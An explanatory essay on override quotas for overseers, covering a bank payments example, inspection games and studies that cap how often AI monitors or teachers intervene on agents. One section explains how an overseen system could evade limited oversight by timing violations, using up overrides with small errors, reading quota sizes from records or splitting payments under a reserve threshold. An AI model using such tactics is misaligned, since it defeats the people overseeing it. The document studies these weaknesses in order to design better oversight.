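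The comparison with overrides is imperfect because money that an agency wastes in September could have paid for something else, whereas an expiring override has no other use. Using one on the last day to correct a small error does no harm if the analyst is probably right. But an analyst with overrides to spare may reverse decisions that are probably correct, perhaps to show that the quota is needed.

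Carry-over has its own drawbacks. According to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, Liebman and Mahoney acknowledge that it gives Congress less control over spending and may lead agencies to put off decisions. An analyst who had saved 30 overrides over a quiet half-year could use them all in one week, which would defeat a quota meant to protect the overseen party from interference.

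### Paying for every override or only for failures

Under a pay-per-use quota of $k$, an overseer whose interventions are right with probability $a$ makes $ka$ corrections on average. Under a loss-on-failure quota, the overseer continues until the $k$-th failure. There are on average $a/(1-a)$ successes for each failure, so the expected number of corrections is

$$\frac{ka}{1-a}.$$

The table gives the results for $k = 5$, if there are always more cases to act on.

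| Accuracy | Pay-per-use: corrections | Pay-per-use: good decisions reversed | Loss-on-failure: corrections | Loss-on-failure: good decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 | 3 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 60% | 3 | 2 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 0.5 | 45 | 5 |
| 100% | 5 | 0 | No limit | 0 |

A loss-on-failure quota never constrains a perfect overseer, and it barely constrains a very good one. If there are only 40 errors a month, an analyst who is right 90 per cent of the time has a slightly better than even chance of correcting all of them before the fifth failure. A pay-per-use quota would stop the same analyst after five overrides.

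But the looser rule also gives a poor overseer more chances to do harm. If both kinds of error are equally bad, an analyst with 40 per cent accuracy adds one error on balance under the pay-per-use quota and 1.7 under loss-on-failure. Loss-on-failure therefore suits a bank that doesn't know how good its analysts are but can tolerate five wrong reversals from each of them. Pay-per-use makes more sense if the aim is to limit all interference, including justified interference.

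The two rules also favour the correction of different errors. When only failed overrides use up the quota, an overseer can correct small errors, provided they are obvious. *Challenge or Pass?* compares two early calls in baseball, where a team loses a challenge only if it fails. Losing one of two challenges would have set the team back by about the same amount in each case, 0.090 and 0.085 runs. Overturning the first call, which came during a rally, was worth 0.782 runs, but overturning the second was worth only 0.032. The batter in the first case therefore needed just 10.3 per cent confidence to justify a challenge, while the player in the second needed 72.6 per cent. This suggests that the errors most likely to go uncorrected under a loss-on-failure quota are those that are both small and hard to see. Under a pay-per-use quota, if a unit were worth as much as before, no level of confidence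 would justify the second challenge.

### Who decides whether an override was right

A loss-on-failure quota needs a trusted way to tell afterwards whether the overseer or the overseen party was right. Cameras do this in tennis, but it is much harder in a bank. If the analyst blocks a payment as fraudulent, the payment never happens, and a customer who insists it was genuine may be the victim of a convincing scam. If the analyst reverses a loan approval, nobody finds out whether the borrower would have repaid.

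The same difficulty arises in *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), where a monitor decides when to interrupt an AI agent. The paper defines an intervention as necessary if the agent would not have reached an acceptable result without it. Researchers can check this in recorded runs that finished without interruption, but once the monitor stops a live run, they can't observe how it would have ended.

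Mistakes by the arbiter use up the quota too. Suppose the arbiter wrongly records one in ten correct overrides as a failure. The analyst with 90 per cent accuracy then makes about 24 corrections before the fifth recorded failure, instead of 45, and even a perfect analyst eventually uses up the quota. The choice of arbiter matters because engineers may have a motive to find fault with overrides of their own system. If an arbiter is accurate, fast and cheap, the bank could let it make every decision, so loss-on-failure quotas are most useful when reliable verdicts are available but too slow or expensive to obtain for every case.

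Statisticians have found a way to top up a limited budget without an arbiter. When they test many hypotheses one after another, each test risks a false discovery, so they set an overall error budget. Under a method called alpha-spending, every test uses up part of the budget and nothing is ever put back. Xu and Ramdas (2020), in *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing*, explain that the allowance for each new test shrinks towards zero, until the tester can discover almost nothing. The name for this is alpha-death. Under alpha-investing, the tester earns back some of the budget with each discovery. In one version, the budget left after $n$ tests is

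$$W(n) = \ell \cdot \max(R_n, 1) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i,$$

where $\ell$ is the target share of false discoveries, $R_n$ is the number of discoveries so far and $\alpha_i$ is the error allowance spent on test $i$.

The tester earns the reward for every discovery, true or false, because it may take years to learn which were true. The method works because the tester knows how often each test would give a false alarm if there were nothing to find. A bank that knew this rate for an automated monitor could add to the monitor's budget in a similar way. Nobody knows the rate for a human analyst. If every override earned the analyst another one, the analyst would face no limit.

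Earned budgets can also make a tester careless. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*, describe "piggybacking", in which a run of early successes builds up enough credit to allow a string of bad decisions later. An analyst who earned credit by catching obvious errors after a faulty update could likewise make a string of bad overrides in the quiet months that followed. They propose letting old successes count for less over time. For a tester who has run out of budget, they suggest a pause followed by a fresh start, or a reset at a fixed date such as the end of a quarter. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021) applies the fading-memory idea to automated detectors of unusual data and calls alpha-death, or running out of budget, their biggest practical problem.

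Chen and colleagues instead limit the probability of interrupting a run that didn't need it. Their monitor looks for warning signs, such as an agent repeating an action and getting an error message. Its evidence score rises with each sign and falls at each step without one, and the monitor intervenes when the score passes a set level. In a test on coding tasks, it cut the text the agent processed and produced by 34 per cent, and interrupted about 14 per cent of the runs it should have left alone. This kind of limit doesn't cap justified interventions, but it relies on new runs resembling the recorded ones.

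### Bursts of errors and system-level stops

None of these rules helps much in a burst of errors. Suppose the payments system makes 50 decisions each working day, and a faulty update makes 20 of them wrong, at a cost of 100 each. Engineers need five days to repair it, so the update causes 100 errors and a loss of 10,000, of which five overrides would prevent 500.

If the analyst instead stops the system at the end of the first day, the bank avoids 80 errors and saves 8,000. It also delays 120 good payments over the remaining four days. At a cost of 5 per delay, the net saving is 7,400, almost 15 times what the overrides save. Stopping the system is better unless each delay costs more than 62.50.

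In an ordinary month, stopping is a poor way to deal with errors, because a one-day stop would prevent two errors with an average total cost of 29 but delay 48 good payments at a cost of 240. Overrides are better suited to scattered errors like these, while a stop makes more sense when errors cluster.

Even an unlimited right to override individual decisions may be useless when software acts faster than people can respond. On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital ran faulty code in the system that sent its orders to the stock market. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2013), the system sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The system averaged roughly 1,500 orders a second, too many for anyone to reverse individually. If the losses built up evenly, stopping the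 system after five minutes would have avoided about $400 million of them.

The right to stop a system does little good if nobody notices the fault. Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that identified an error, but the firm didn't act on them. The emails were not designed as alerts, and the SEC also faulted the firm for lacking adequate written procedures for responding to serious incidents.

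Counting stops against the override quota leaves fewer overrides for ordinary errors. With a 5 per cent chance of a faulty update in the coming month, keeping one override for a stop is worth 5 per cent of 7,400, or 370. No ordinary error in the example costs more than 100, so the analyst should save the last override for most of the month. The bank would in effect have four overrides for ordinary errors, and it would have no protection against a faulty update if the analyst forgot to save the fifth.

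Overseers have options between reversing one decision and halting everything. In an example from medical imaging, Gaube and colleagues describe a clinical lead who suspends an AI tool only for the conditions it is getting wrong. The bank could similarly suspend automatic payments to new recipients and let the rest continue.

### Late discoveries and faulty rules

A quota that resets each month favours errors that come to light quickly. UK Finance notes that some scams run for months or years before the victim realises, and that victims of romance scams make 9.7 payments on average. An analyst who blocks the tenth payment uses one override and recovers none of the earlier nine. If the bank allows late reversals, it has to decide whether they count against the quota for the month of the error or the month of discovery. Under a loss-on-failure quota, the analyst may also not know how many units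 are left while verdicts are pending.

AI agents working through long tasks show a similar delay between a mistake and its visible effects. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In the 88 runs from their main dataset, the original fault typically appeared 18 per cent of the way through, and the visible failure followed after a further 67 per cent of the run. In 72 per cent of all 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents rarely acted on it. An overseer who waits for visible trouble will therefore often intervene long after the mistake that caused it.

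By then, correcting a single step may not help. In Wang and colleagues' analysis, returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the agent would have repeated the fault because it lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop. Agents that did respond to a problem typically changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it. Under a quota that counts each override, an overseer could use several on the consequences of one belief. These judgements came from an AI model following written instructions, and the researchers did not rerun the tasks to test them.

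The payments system could have the same kind of fault. Suppose all 36 small errors come from one badly written rule, such as one that misreads a common type of invoice. Reversing one of these errors saves 5, while correcting the rule at the start of the month saves 180, more than reversing any of the large errors. The correction also saves that amount again every month. If the analyst could use one of the five interventions to change the rule and the other four on the large errors, the entire loss of 580 would disappear.

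Front-line overseers often lack that power. In Gaube and colleagues' framework, people who watch a system in real time correct single outputs, while developers retrain or redesign it. Developers need to hear about small errors to find their cause, and a tight quota can keep those errors hidden. An analyst who saves overrides for large errors will reverse only one small error a month, too few to reveal a pattern. The bank can avoid this by letting the analyst report any number of suspected errors without using up an override.

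## Incentives: overseers with aims of their own and systems that wait for an empty quota

So far we have assumed that the analyst wants what the bank wants and that the payments system has no aims of its own. Economists and game theorists have studied what happens when either assumption fails. If the overseer wants to override more often than is good for the bank, a quota can improve decisions even when the overseer judges every case correctly. But if the overseen party wants to break the rules and can count overrides, it can wait until the quota is used up.

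### Making an overseer choose

Suppose the analyst gets the blame when a fraudulent payment goes through but hears nothing from customers whose genuine payments are blocked. The analyst then gains $H$ from reversing a bad approval and $L$ from reversing a good one, with $H > L > 0$. Without a cap, the analyst reverses every approval. Asking the analyst to reverse only the bad ones does not change this, because the analyst can call any payment suspicious.

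Under a cap, an analyst who reverses a good decision has one fewer reversal left for a bad one, and so loses $H - L$. The analyst therefore reverses the bad decisions first, even though nobody checks individual cases or changes what the analyst wants. The probation officers described earlier, who nearly always overrode risk levels upwards, may have had a one-sided aim of this kind.

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, turned this idea into a general theorem. They credit an early version to the economist Robert Townsend, who in 1982 studied two people sharing the risk of one person's uncertain income. Limiting how often that person could claim a bad year brought the pair close to the efficient arrangement.

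Their first example is a vote by two people on a proposal. Each is for or against it with strength 1 or 2, and all four attitudes are equally likely. Ideally the side with the stronger feelings would win, but if they were simply asked, both people would always claim a strength of 2. With two proposals, each person can be allowed to claim strong feelings about only one, which gives them an incentive to name the one that matters more to them. With $K$ proposals, each person must report each of the four attitudes on exactly a quarter of them.

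The theorem covers any target rule that is efficient, meaning no other rule would make one participant better off on average without making another worse off. There is an equilibrium in which everyone lies as little as the quota permits, and in every equilibrium the participants' average benefits approach those of the target rule as the number of linked decisions grows. The proof uses the law of large numbers to show that the actual mix of cases will usually be close to the expected mix, so the quota forces few lies. It also shows that nobody gains by swapping two honest reports. The other participants face the same mix of reports either way, so a swap that helped would improve on a rule that is already efficient. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected a bound on the number of lies, and the theorem holds with the looser bound.

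"Efficient" here refers to the participants' own preferences. If the analyst is the only participant, the efficient rule is whatever the analyst likes best, which is no use to the bank. Ball and Kattwinkel (2023) show in *Quota Mechanisms* that a quota can approximate the employer's target rule if the overseer could not gain by permuting the kinds of case, for example by treating bad decisions as good and good ones as bad. The biased analyst meets this condition, because the analyst loses $H - L$ by moving an override from a bad decision to a good one.

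The bank doesn't need to know how biased the analyst is, because the choice of cases is the same for any $H$ above $L$. Frankel (2014), in *Aligned Delegation*, makes this the main argument for quotas. In one example, a school knows that a teacher will give better students higher grades, but not whether the teacher is too generous or too harsh. If the school fixes how many students get each grade, every type of teacher ranks the students honestly, and no other rule gives the school a better worst-case result. In an example with evenly spread student quality, ranking $N$ students achieves $(N-1)/(N+1)$ of the benefit the school would get from a teacher who shares its aims, or 80 per cent for nine students. Frankel (2016), in *Delegating Multiple Decisions*, shows that caps against a known bias also come close to the ideal when there are many independent decisions.

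### A hundred cases and ten overrides

Suppose the analyst reviews 100 cases a month, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of deserving an override, and the cap is ten. The biased analyst always uses all ten. If exactly ten cases deserve an override, every decision ends up right. In about 42 per cent of months, more than ten cases deserve one, and some errors go uncorrected. In about 45 per cent of months, fewer than ten do, and the analyst uses the remaining overrides on good decisions.

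On average, 2.4 decisions a month end up wrong, half because the analyst leaves an error uncorrected and half because the analyst reverses a good decision. Ten would be wrong with no overseer, and with no cap this analyst would reverse all 90 good decisions. Ball and Kattwinkel prove a bound that holds for any base rate, the share of cases that deserve the intervention. If a regulator sets a doctor's prescription quota at the true base rate, on average at most five patients in 100 get the wrong medication.

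| Cases | Cap | Chance that more cases deserve an override than the cap allows | Average wrong decisions | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 26% | 0.7 | 7.0% |
| 100 | 10 | 42% | 2.4 | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 47% | 7.6 | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 49% | 24 | 0.2% |

As the number of cases grows, the chance that the cap will be too low rises towards one half, but the size of the mismatch relative to the number of cases shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$.

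A cap of ten is best only if leaving an error in place is about as harmful as reversing a good decision. An eleventh override corrects an error if more than ten cases deserve one, and otherwise reverses a good decision. If leaving an error in place is nine times as harmful, the bank should keep raising the cap as long as the chance of needing another override exceeds 10 per cent, which gives a cap of 14.

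### Where the argument breaks down

The calculation depends heavily on bad decisions being independent of one another. Suppose that in nine months out of ten only five of the 100 decisions are bad, and in the tenth a faulty update makes 55 of them bad. The average is still ten a month. But with a cap of ten, the analyst reverses five good decisions in each quiet month and leaves 45 bad ones in place in the tenth. That averages nine wrong decisions a month, barely better than having no overseer. Handling more cases doesn't help, because one update affects them all. Guo and Horner (2015) reach a similar conclusion about sharing out goods over time without payments. They find that the longer a person's need for the good tends to persist, the less efficient the best available scheme is.

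More cases do not correct a cap based on the wrong base rate. If 15 per cent of decisions deserve an override and the cap is 10 per cent, 5 per cent of decisions will be wrong even with a million cases. The bank could ask the analyst for the right figure, but an analyst who wants more overrides will exaggerate. If the bank allows anything between 5 and 15 per cent, the analyst will always use 15. The bank could set the cap from a trial month in which the analyst's reports have no effect, but an analyst who knows the results will determine the cap has a reason to report more errors. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that no scheme of this kind works across a range of base rates, except where the target rule already gives the overseer what they want.

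A charge for each override would avoid the problem. At any price between $L$ and $H$, the analyst pays to reverse bad decisions and leaves good ones alone, however many of each there are. The bank would need a rough idea of $L$ and $H$ and some way to make the charge matter to the analyst.

A cap also fails when the overseer wants to override different cases, not just more of them. In an example from Ball and Kattwinkel, one person reports how much a public project would benefit or harm each of two people. The efficient rule approves the project two-thirds of the time, and so does the reporter's favourite rule, which ignores the effect on the other person. A quota on approvals therefore can't rule out one while allowing the other. Similarly, an analyst who cares only about corporate clients could use all ten overrides on them without exceeding the cap. Frankel avoids this problem by assuming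 that both sides agree on which cases deserve the stronger response.

Quotas with several categories can lead to more mistakes than they require. Suppose the analyst has three payments and must leave one alone, delay one and block one, but two should be left alone and one should be delayed. Blocking one of the good payments would meet the quota with a single mistake. The analyst may well prefer to make two mistakes, delaying a good payment and blocking the one that should only have been delayed. With more categories, the number of mistakes can grow, up to one fewer than the number of categories.

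### When cases arrive one at a time

Unlike the school and the voters, who see all their cases before they decide, a bank analyst must compare the case at hand with cases that haven't arrived. Two people who would rank any set of known cases identically can then disagree about when to act. Frankel gives an example with two decisions and one chance to act, where each case is weak, middling or strong with equal probability. Both parties would act on the stronger case if they could see the two together. But if the first case is middling, one prefers to act now and the other to wait, because they disagree about how a middling case compares with an unknown one. A quota then no longer makes the overseer behave as the employer would.

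An overseer may also hoard favourable decisions. Ball and Kattwinkel describe an agent who cares about the outcome in only one kind of case, saves the favourable decisions for it and uses the least favourable ones everywhere else. With ten kinds of case, this makes at least 80 per cent of decisions wrong, no matter how patient the agent is. The result depends on the agent being completely indifferent to the other nine kinds. If it cares even slightly about getting them right, the errors eventually disappear as it becomes more patient, though possibly very slowly.

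Casella (2005), in *Storable votes*, studies saving in a committee, with the governing council of the European Central Bank as the model. Each member receives one vote per meeting and may keep it for later. Take two members and two meetings, with the strength of each member's preference spread evenly between 0 and 1. Casting a vote at the first meeting raises the chance of winning by a quarter, whatever the other member does. Keeping it for the second meeting has an expected value of 1/8. The member should therefore vote at the first meeting when

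$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,s \ge \tfrac{1}{8}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad s \ge \tfrac{1}{2},$$

where $s$ is the strength of the preference. The 1/8 is a reserve value, and it comes from the same comparison as in the stopping models.

On a scale where tossing a coin at both meetings scores 0 for each member, ordinary voting scores 0.25, storable votes 0.28, and always siding with the stronger preference 0.33. Casella found counterexamples with more than two voters, but expects the gain to hold in committees that are large enough, are not too polarised, or meet over a long period. The gain also seems to survive imperfect play. In laboratory tests reported in *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006), participants didn't follow the equilibrium strategies, but they cast more votes when they cared more, and the results came very close to the predicted efficiency.

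Some oversight has no natural end. Frankel (2016), in *Discounted quotas*, extends quotas to endless series of decisions by giving later uses less weight, so that the total remains finite. The quota then works like a savings account. With a discount factor of 0.99 per case and a limit of 10 per cent, the overseer starts with a balance of ten overrides, and any unused balance grows by about 1 per cent with each case. An overseer who overrides one case in ten can continue forever, because the growth replaces what is used. One who overrides the first ten cases in a row has less than half an override left and must wait about 72 cases for the balance to reach one again. An overseer who uses up the whole balance never gets another override, much like statistical testers who suffer alpha-death.

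### A violator who can count

All these results treat bad decisions as chance events that happen at the same rate whether or not the overseer has any overrides left. But a system with aims of its own can choose when to misbehave. Game theorists have studied this problem since the Cold War, when they asked how a few permitted inspections could enforce an arms treaty. Melvin Dresher analysed the basic game, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a general solution.

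An inspector has $m$ inspections to use over $n$ periods. The other side may violate a treaty once, in a period of its choice, and can see when inspections take place. The inspector gets 1 for catching the violation, −1 if it goes uncaught and 0 if it never happens. The other side gets the opposite. An inspection always detects a violation that occurs in the same period.

Take one inspection and two periods. If the inspector uses it in the first period and the other side obeys, the second period is unprotected and a violation follows, worth −1. If the inspector waits and the other side obeys, the inspection covers the second period and no violation occurs. The payoffs to the inspector, depending on what each side does in the first period, are therefore:

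| | Other side obeys | Other side violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect now | −1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0 | −1 |

Any predictable choice can be exploited, so the inspector should inspect with a probability $p$ that makes obeying and violating equally attractive to the other side:

$$-p = p - (1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

The value of the game to the inspector is −1/3. Longer games have the same structure, with the value of the remaining game in the left-hand column. For $n$ periods and $m$ inspections, with $m$ no greater than $n$, the solution is

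$$v(n,m) = -\,\frac{\binom{n-1}{m}}{\sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom{n}{i}}.$$

With one inspection this simplifies to $-(n-1)/(n+1)$, which gives −1/3 for two periods and −3/5 for four.

| Inspections | 2 periods | 4 periods | 10 periods | 20 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.33 | −0.60 | −0.82 | −0.90 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.27 | −0.64 | −0.81 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.54 |

The penalty for getting caught matters as much as the number of inspections. With a penalty of $b$ instead of 1, one inspection in four periods is worth $-3/(4+b)$. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 improves the value from −0.60 to −0.21, a larger gain than a second inspection would bring. An override on its own only undoes the decision, so $b = 0$ and the value falls to −0.75. Even that value holds only if the game ends once the inspector catches a violation, and a system that stays in service after an override can try again.

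The analyst has one advantage over the inspector, who must use up an inspection before knowing whether there is anything to find. An analyst who reads each decision first and recognises a serious violation on sight can reverse it as long as one override remains. The inspection game therefore fits override quotas best when the overseer must act on suspicion, or when the quota limits checks as well as reversals.

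Even an analyst who judges every decision correctly can run out of overrides, though, if the system makes small errors to use them up, as described earlier. After reversing five errors costing 5 each, the analyst could not stop a fraudulent transfer of 1,000. This doesn't work under a loss-on-failure quota, because reversing a genuine error doesn't use up an override. The system would instead have to make good decisions that look bad enough for the analyst to reverse them by mistake.

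### Random timing, hidden balances, renewal and reserves

The values above already assume random timing. An inspector who always checked the first of four periods would get −1 instead of −0.60. The mathematician Michael Maschler showed that the inspector can do better still by committing to the lottery in public, for instance with a roulette wheel that both sides can watch. This helps when a caught violation is also bad for the inspector, because it means that deterrence has failed. If a caught violation is half as bad for the inspector as an uncaught one, and there is one inspection for two periods, commitment improves the inspector's result from −2/3 to −1/3.

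Von Stengel shows that the other side responds to this commitment by obeying as long as any inspections remain. Once they run out, it violates in every remaining period, up to the number of violations it wants to commit. In the two-period game, this leaves a one-in-three chance of a violation in the second period.

Hiding the balance removes the signal that the violator is waiting for. If the violator couldn't see inspections at all, one inspection in two periods would be worth 0 instead of −0.33, and one in four would be worth −0.50 instead of −0.60. So most of the loss in the longer game comes from having too few inspections, which secrecy can't fix.

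Overrides are harder to hide than inspections, because the overseen party can usually see that its decision didn't stand. The bank could hide the size of the quota instead. Suppose it secretly draws a number from three to seven each month. After five overrides, the system can infer only that the quota was five, six or seven, so there is still a two-in-three chance that the bank has an override left for a serious violation. The bank would have to keep the number out of any records the system can read. Von Stengel suggests avoiding a visible end by fixing the overall frequency of inspections instead of their number. If every period has an independent one-in-four chance of inspection, no period is safe for a violator, and the value is again −0.50. However, the workload becomes unpredictable, with no inspection in about a third of four-period stretches and two or more in about a quarter.

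Renewing a quota more often can make matters worse if the total number of inspections stays the same. Two inspections that the inspector can use at any time over four periods are worth −0.27. Limiting the inspector to one in the first two periods and one in the last two lowers that value to −0.50, because an inspection in the first period guarantees that there will be none in the second.

Granting extra overrides whenever the quota runs out would close that gap, but the quota would no longer restrain a biased overseer, who could override freely and ask for more. Renewal could instead depend on past restraint. In *Repeated delegation*, Lipnowski and Ramos (2020) study an employer who relies on a biased adviser to assess projects. The employer rewards restraint by letting some bad projects through later, but can't credibly promise such rewards forever. A bank that offered its analyst extra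 overrides next year in return for using fewer now might face the same problem.

The most direct defence against a system that deliberately exhausts the quota is to reserve some overrides for serious cases. If one of the five overrides is available only for payments above 500, the analyst corrects four of the small errors instead of five, gives up a saving of 5, and can still stop the transfer of 1,000. To exhaust the reserve first, the system would have to misbehave on a scale likely to attract attention. The bank has to define a serious case by something the analyst can't adjust, such as the amount of the payment, or a biased analyst will label routine cases serious. But a system that knew the threshold could split the 1,000 into three payments, each too small for the reserve.

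## Experiments that limit how often an AI may intervene

The stopping rules described earlier assume that the overseer can work out how much each intervention would help. Researchers can drop that assumption by letting one program intervene on another a limited number of times and scoring the results. In chess, where the helper is far stronger than the player, every extra intervention raises the score. Monitors of AI agents often do harm, and some get better results when they intervene less.

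Researchers have used such budgets in reinforcement learning, where a program learns a task by trial and error. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) defines a teaching task in which a teacher program may advise a learner only a fixed number of times. According to *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the teacher can give all its advice at the start, on the view that early situations matter most for learning, or save it for situations whose importance passes a threshold. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) applies a budget to robots that call for human help when a situation is unfamiliar or risky.

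### How much a few strong moves are worth

All three engines in Keren's chess games, described earlier, are copies of the program Stockfish. The two players, White and Black, are each rated 1500, the level of someone past the beginner stage, and White's helper is rated 3190. A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5, and each average covers a million games. Without help, White averages 0.515.

| Interventions allowed | Random timing | Tuned thresholds | Look-ahead rule |
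|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 | not tested |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.907 | not tested |
| 5 | 0.585 | not tested | not tested |

One move at a random point in the game doesn't help White, even from a program stronger than the world champion. Presumably the weak engine finds a good enough move in most positions by itself.

Under the threshold rule, the helper simulates ten moves that the weak engine might make and ten of its own, and estimates White's expected score after each. It steps in if its own moves are better on average by at least a set margin. Keren tuned a separate margin for each intervention. The best margins, in order of intervention, are 0.205 with one intervention, 0.141 and 0.199 with two, and 0.133, 0.147 and 0.193 with three.

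The margins rise because the reserve value rises as the helper uses up its interventions, as in the stopping recursion. When the helper starts with one, two or three interventions, the margin for the last one is about 0.2, perhaps because a helper with one intervention left faces much the same choice however many it started with. Keren tuned the four-intervention case on a faster, approximate simulation, and its last margin is higher, at about 0.25.

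These margins stay the same throughout the game, although an unused intervention loses its value as the end approaches. The look-ahead rule accounts for this. At each move, the helper estimates how much an intervention would add to White's final score if the weak engines then played on alone. It compares this with the best gain it can expect from waiting, which it learned to predict from 100,000 stored games. It intervenes if acting now is at least as good as waiting, give or take a tuned margin. With one intervention, the look-ahead rule raises White's score by 0.19 over unaided play, compared with 0.14 for the threshold rule.

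To see whether better timing could add more, Keren played out two versions of each game. In one, the helper intervened the first time the look-ahead rule was triggered, and in the other it waited until the next time. Taking the better result from each pair raised the average from 0.705 to 0.743. Part of that increase is luck, because the better of two uncertain results tends to beat either one even when timing makes no difference.

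With three interventions allowed, the helper used all three in only 44 per cent of games, since White was often winning already. Keren suggests averaging the quota over many games, which would turn it into a rate limit and let the helper intervene more in the games that need it.

A cap can only lower the score here, because the helper's moves are nearly always better than the ones they replace. People would probably gain less than the weak engine did. Keren compared how engines and human players of about the same rating finished games from similar positions. When White's expected score at move 30 was 0.75, engines averaged 0.81 and people 0.64. The average difference across positions was about 0.08, so Keren estimates that a human player would score roughly 0.63 with one well-timed intervention.

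### When the best move is the wrong help

A strong engine rates a move assuming that strong play will follow. Suppose a sacrifice would give an expert an expected score of 0.9 but a beginner only 0.4, because the beginner won't find the follow-up. A simple exchange of pieces would give the expert 0.7 and the beginner 0.6. If the beginner's expected score without help is 0.5, the sacrifice lowers it by 0.1 and the exchange raises it by 0.1, even though the engine rates the sacrifice higher.

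Narayanan and colleagues define the gain from playing move $a$ in position $s$ as

$$\Delta(s,a) = Q_H(s,a) - V_H(s).$$

Here $V_H(s)$ is the human's expected score when choosing every move alone, and $Q_H(s,a)$ is the expected score if the assistant plays $a$ and the human plays the rest. An assistant with a single intervention should use it at the point in the game where $\Delta$ is largest, and play the move with the highest $Q_H$.

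Both quantities depend on how people of a given strength play. Narayanan and colleagues estimated them with a neural network trained on 256 million positions from online games, with the players' ratings as an input. They then simulated single interventions in 500,000 positions, comparing Stockfish's choice with the human-aware move, the one with the highest $Q_H$. The human-aware move won more often at every rating, by over 2 percentage points for players rated 800 but only about 0.3 points for those rated 2400. Strong players are better at following up the engine's move, so allowing for their mistakes helps them less.

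Which assistant does better also depends on how often it can intervene. In simulated full games, the human-aware assistant did better than Stockfish when it could override up to half of the moves of players rated 800, but only up to about 5 per cent of the moves of players rated 2400. Above those levels, Stockfish's choices worked better, because the assistant was playing so much of the game that the human's weaknesses mattered less.

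These simulations give the human-aware method an advantage, because the same network both chose the moves and played the human's part. Narayanan and colleagues therefore recruited 20 chess players to play a total of 600 games against the network. Each game started just after one of three moves: the human's own, Stockfish's or the human-aware one. Players rated below 2000 won significantly more often after the human-aware move than after either of the others. At the lowest ratings, their win rate was more than 35 percentage points higher after the human-aware move than after Stockfish's.

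That lead is far larger than anyone should expect in ordinary play. The researchers used only positions where the network predicted an advantage of at least 20 points, because the usual difference is so small that detecting it could have taken tens of thousands of games. Even in these positions, the strongest players did equally well after Stockfish's move, so the network seems to have underestimated them. The players also couldn't refuse the suggested move, and the study didn't test when to intervene.

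The same problem can arise outside chess whenever the overseer corrects one step and leaves the rest to another person or system. If the bank's analyst overrides one payment in a linked series, the payments system may handle the remaining payments badly if it has never processed a partly cancelled series.

### AI overseers that step in too readily

A cap on interventions might make an AI overseer more selective. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a small language model worked through 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. An AI "teacher" saw the model's reasoning 50 characters at a time and could intervene once per problem by sending it a message.

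The four teacher models intervened on 90 per cent of the problems, after seeing an average of only 18 per cent of the student's reasoning. Two of them intervened on at least 98 per cent of the problems that the student would have solved alone. About a quarter of all interventions turned a wrong answer into a right one, while 5 per cent turned a right answer into a wrong one. When the teachers could read the whole attempt and knew whether the answer was right, they intervened on 54 per cent of problems, and only 1 per cent of their interventions made a right answer wrong. Much of the over-intervention therefore happened because the teachers acted before they knew whether the student needed help.

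Teo and colleagues also asked 50 people to act as teachers on 30 of the brain teasers. They intervened less often and later than the models. Telling the models to intervene only if truly necessary made little difference.

This quota gave the teachers little reason to hold back, because an intervention saved on one problem could not be used on another. The only reason to wait was to see more of the same student's reasoning. A quota of 150 interventions across all 1,500 problems would have forced the teachers to choose which problems to intervene on, and the experiment did not test how well they would do that.

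In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested a limit of three interventions on AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Each agent could take up to 15 actions. The researchers trained a monitor to predict failure. Given one sample from a failing run and one from a successful run, the monitor ranked the failing one as riskier 94 per cent of the time. When it estimated a chance of failure above 60 per cent, it either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

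The table shows the percentage of tasks that three agents completed. HotpotQA contains questions that require several facts, and ALFWorld contains simulated household tasks. The ranges cover four versions of the monitor.

| Agent | HotpotQA, alone | HotpotQA, monitored | ALFWorld, alone | ALFWorld, monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57 | 50–55 | 6 | 7–9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70 | 67–70 | 15 | 13–16 |
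| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64 | 35–39 | 16 | 15–17 |

An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed, but it can also derail one that would have succeeded. Write $f$ for the share of runs that fail without help, $r$ for the share of those that the monitor rescues, and $d$ for the share of successful runs that it derails. The success rate changes by

$$f r - (1-f)\,d, \qquad\text{which is positive when}\qquad f > \frac{d}{r+d}.$$

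This condition has the same form as the ordinary threshold for an override, but uses the rates of derailment and rescue instead of the two costs. In a pilot with Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, the monitor rescued 12 per cent of failing runs and derailed 56 per cent of successful ones. Intervention therefore improves the success rate only if more than 82 per cent of runs would fail without it. The actual failure rate was 89 per cent, so the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. With the same rates of rescue and derailment, the success rate of an agent that failed half the time would fall by 22 points.

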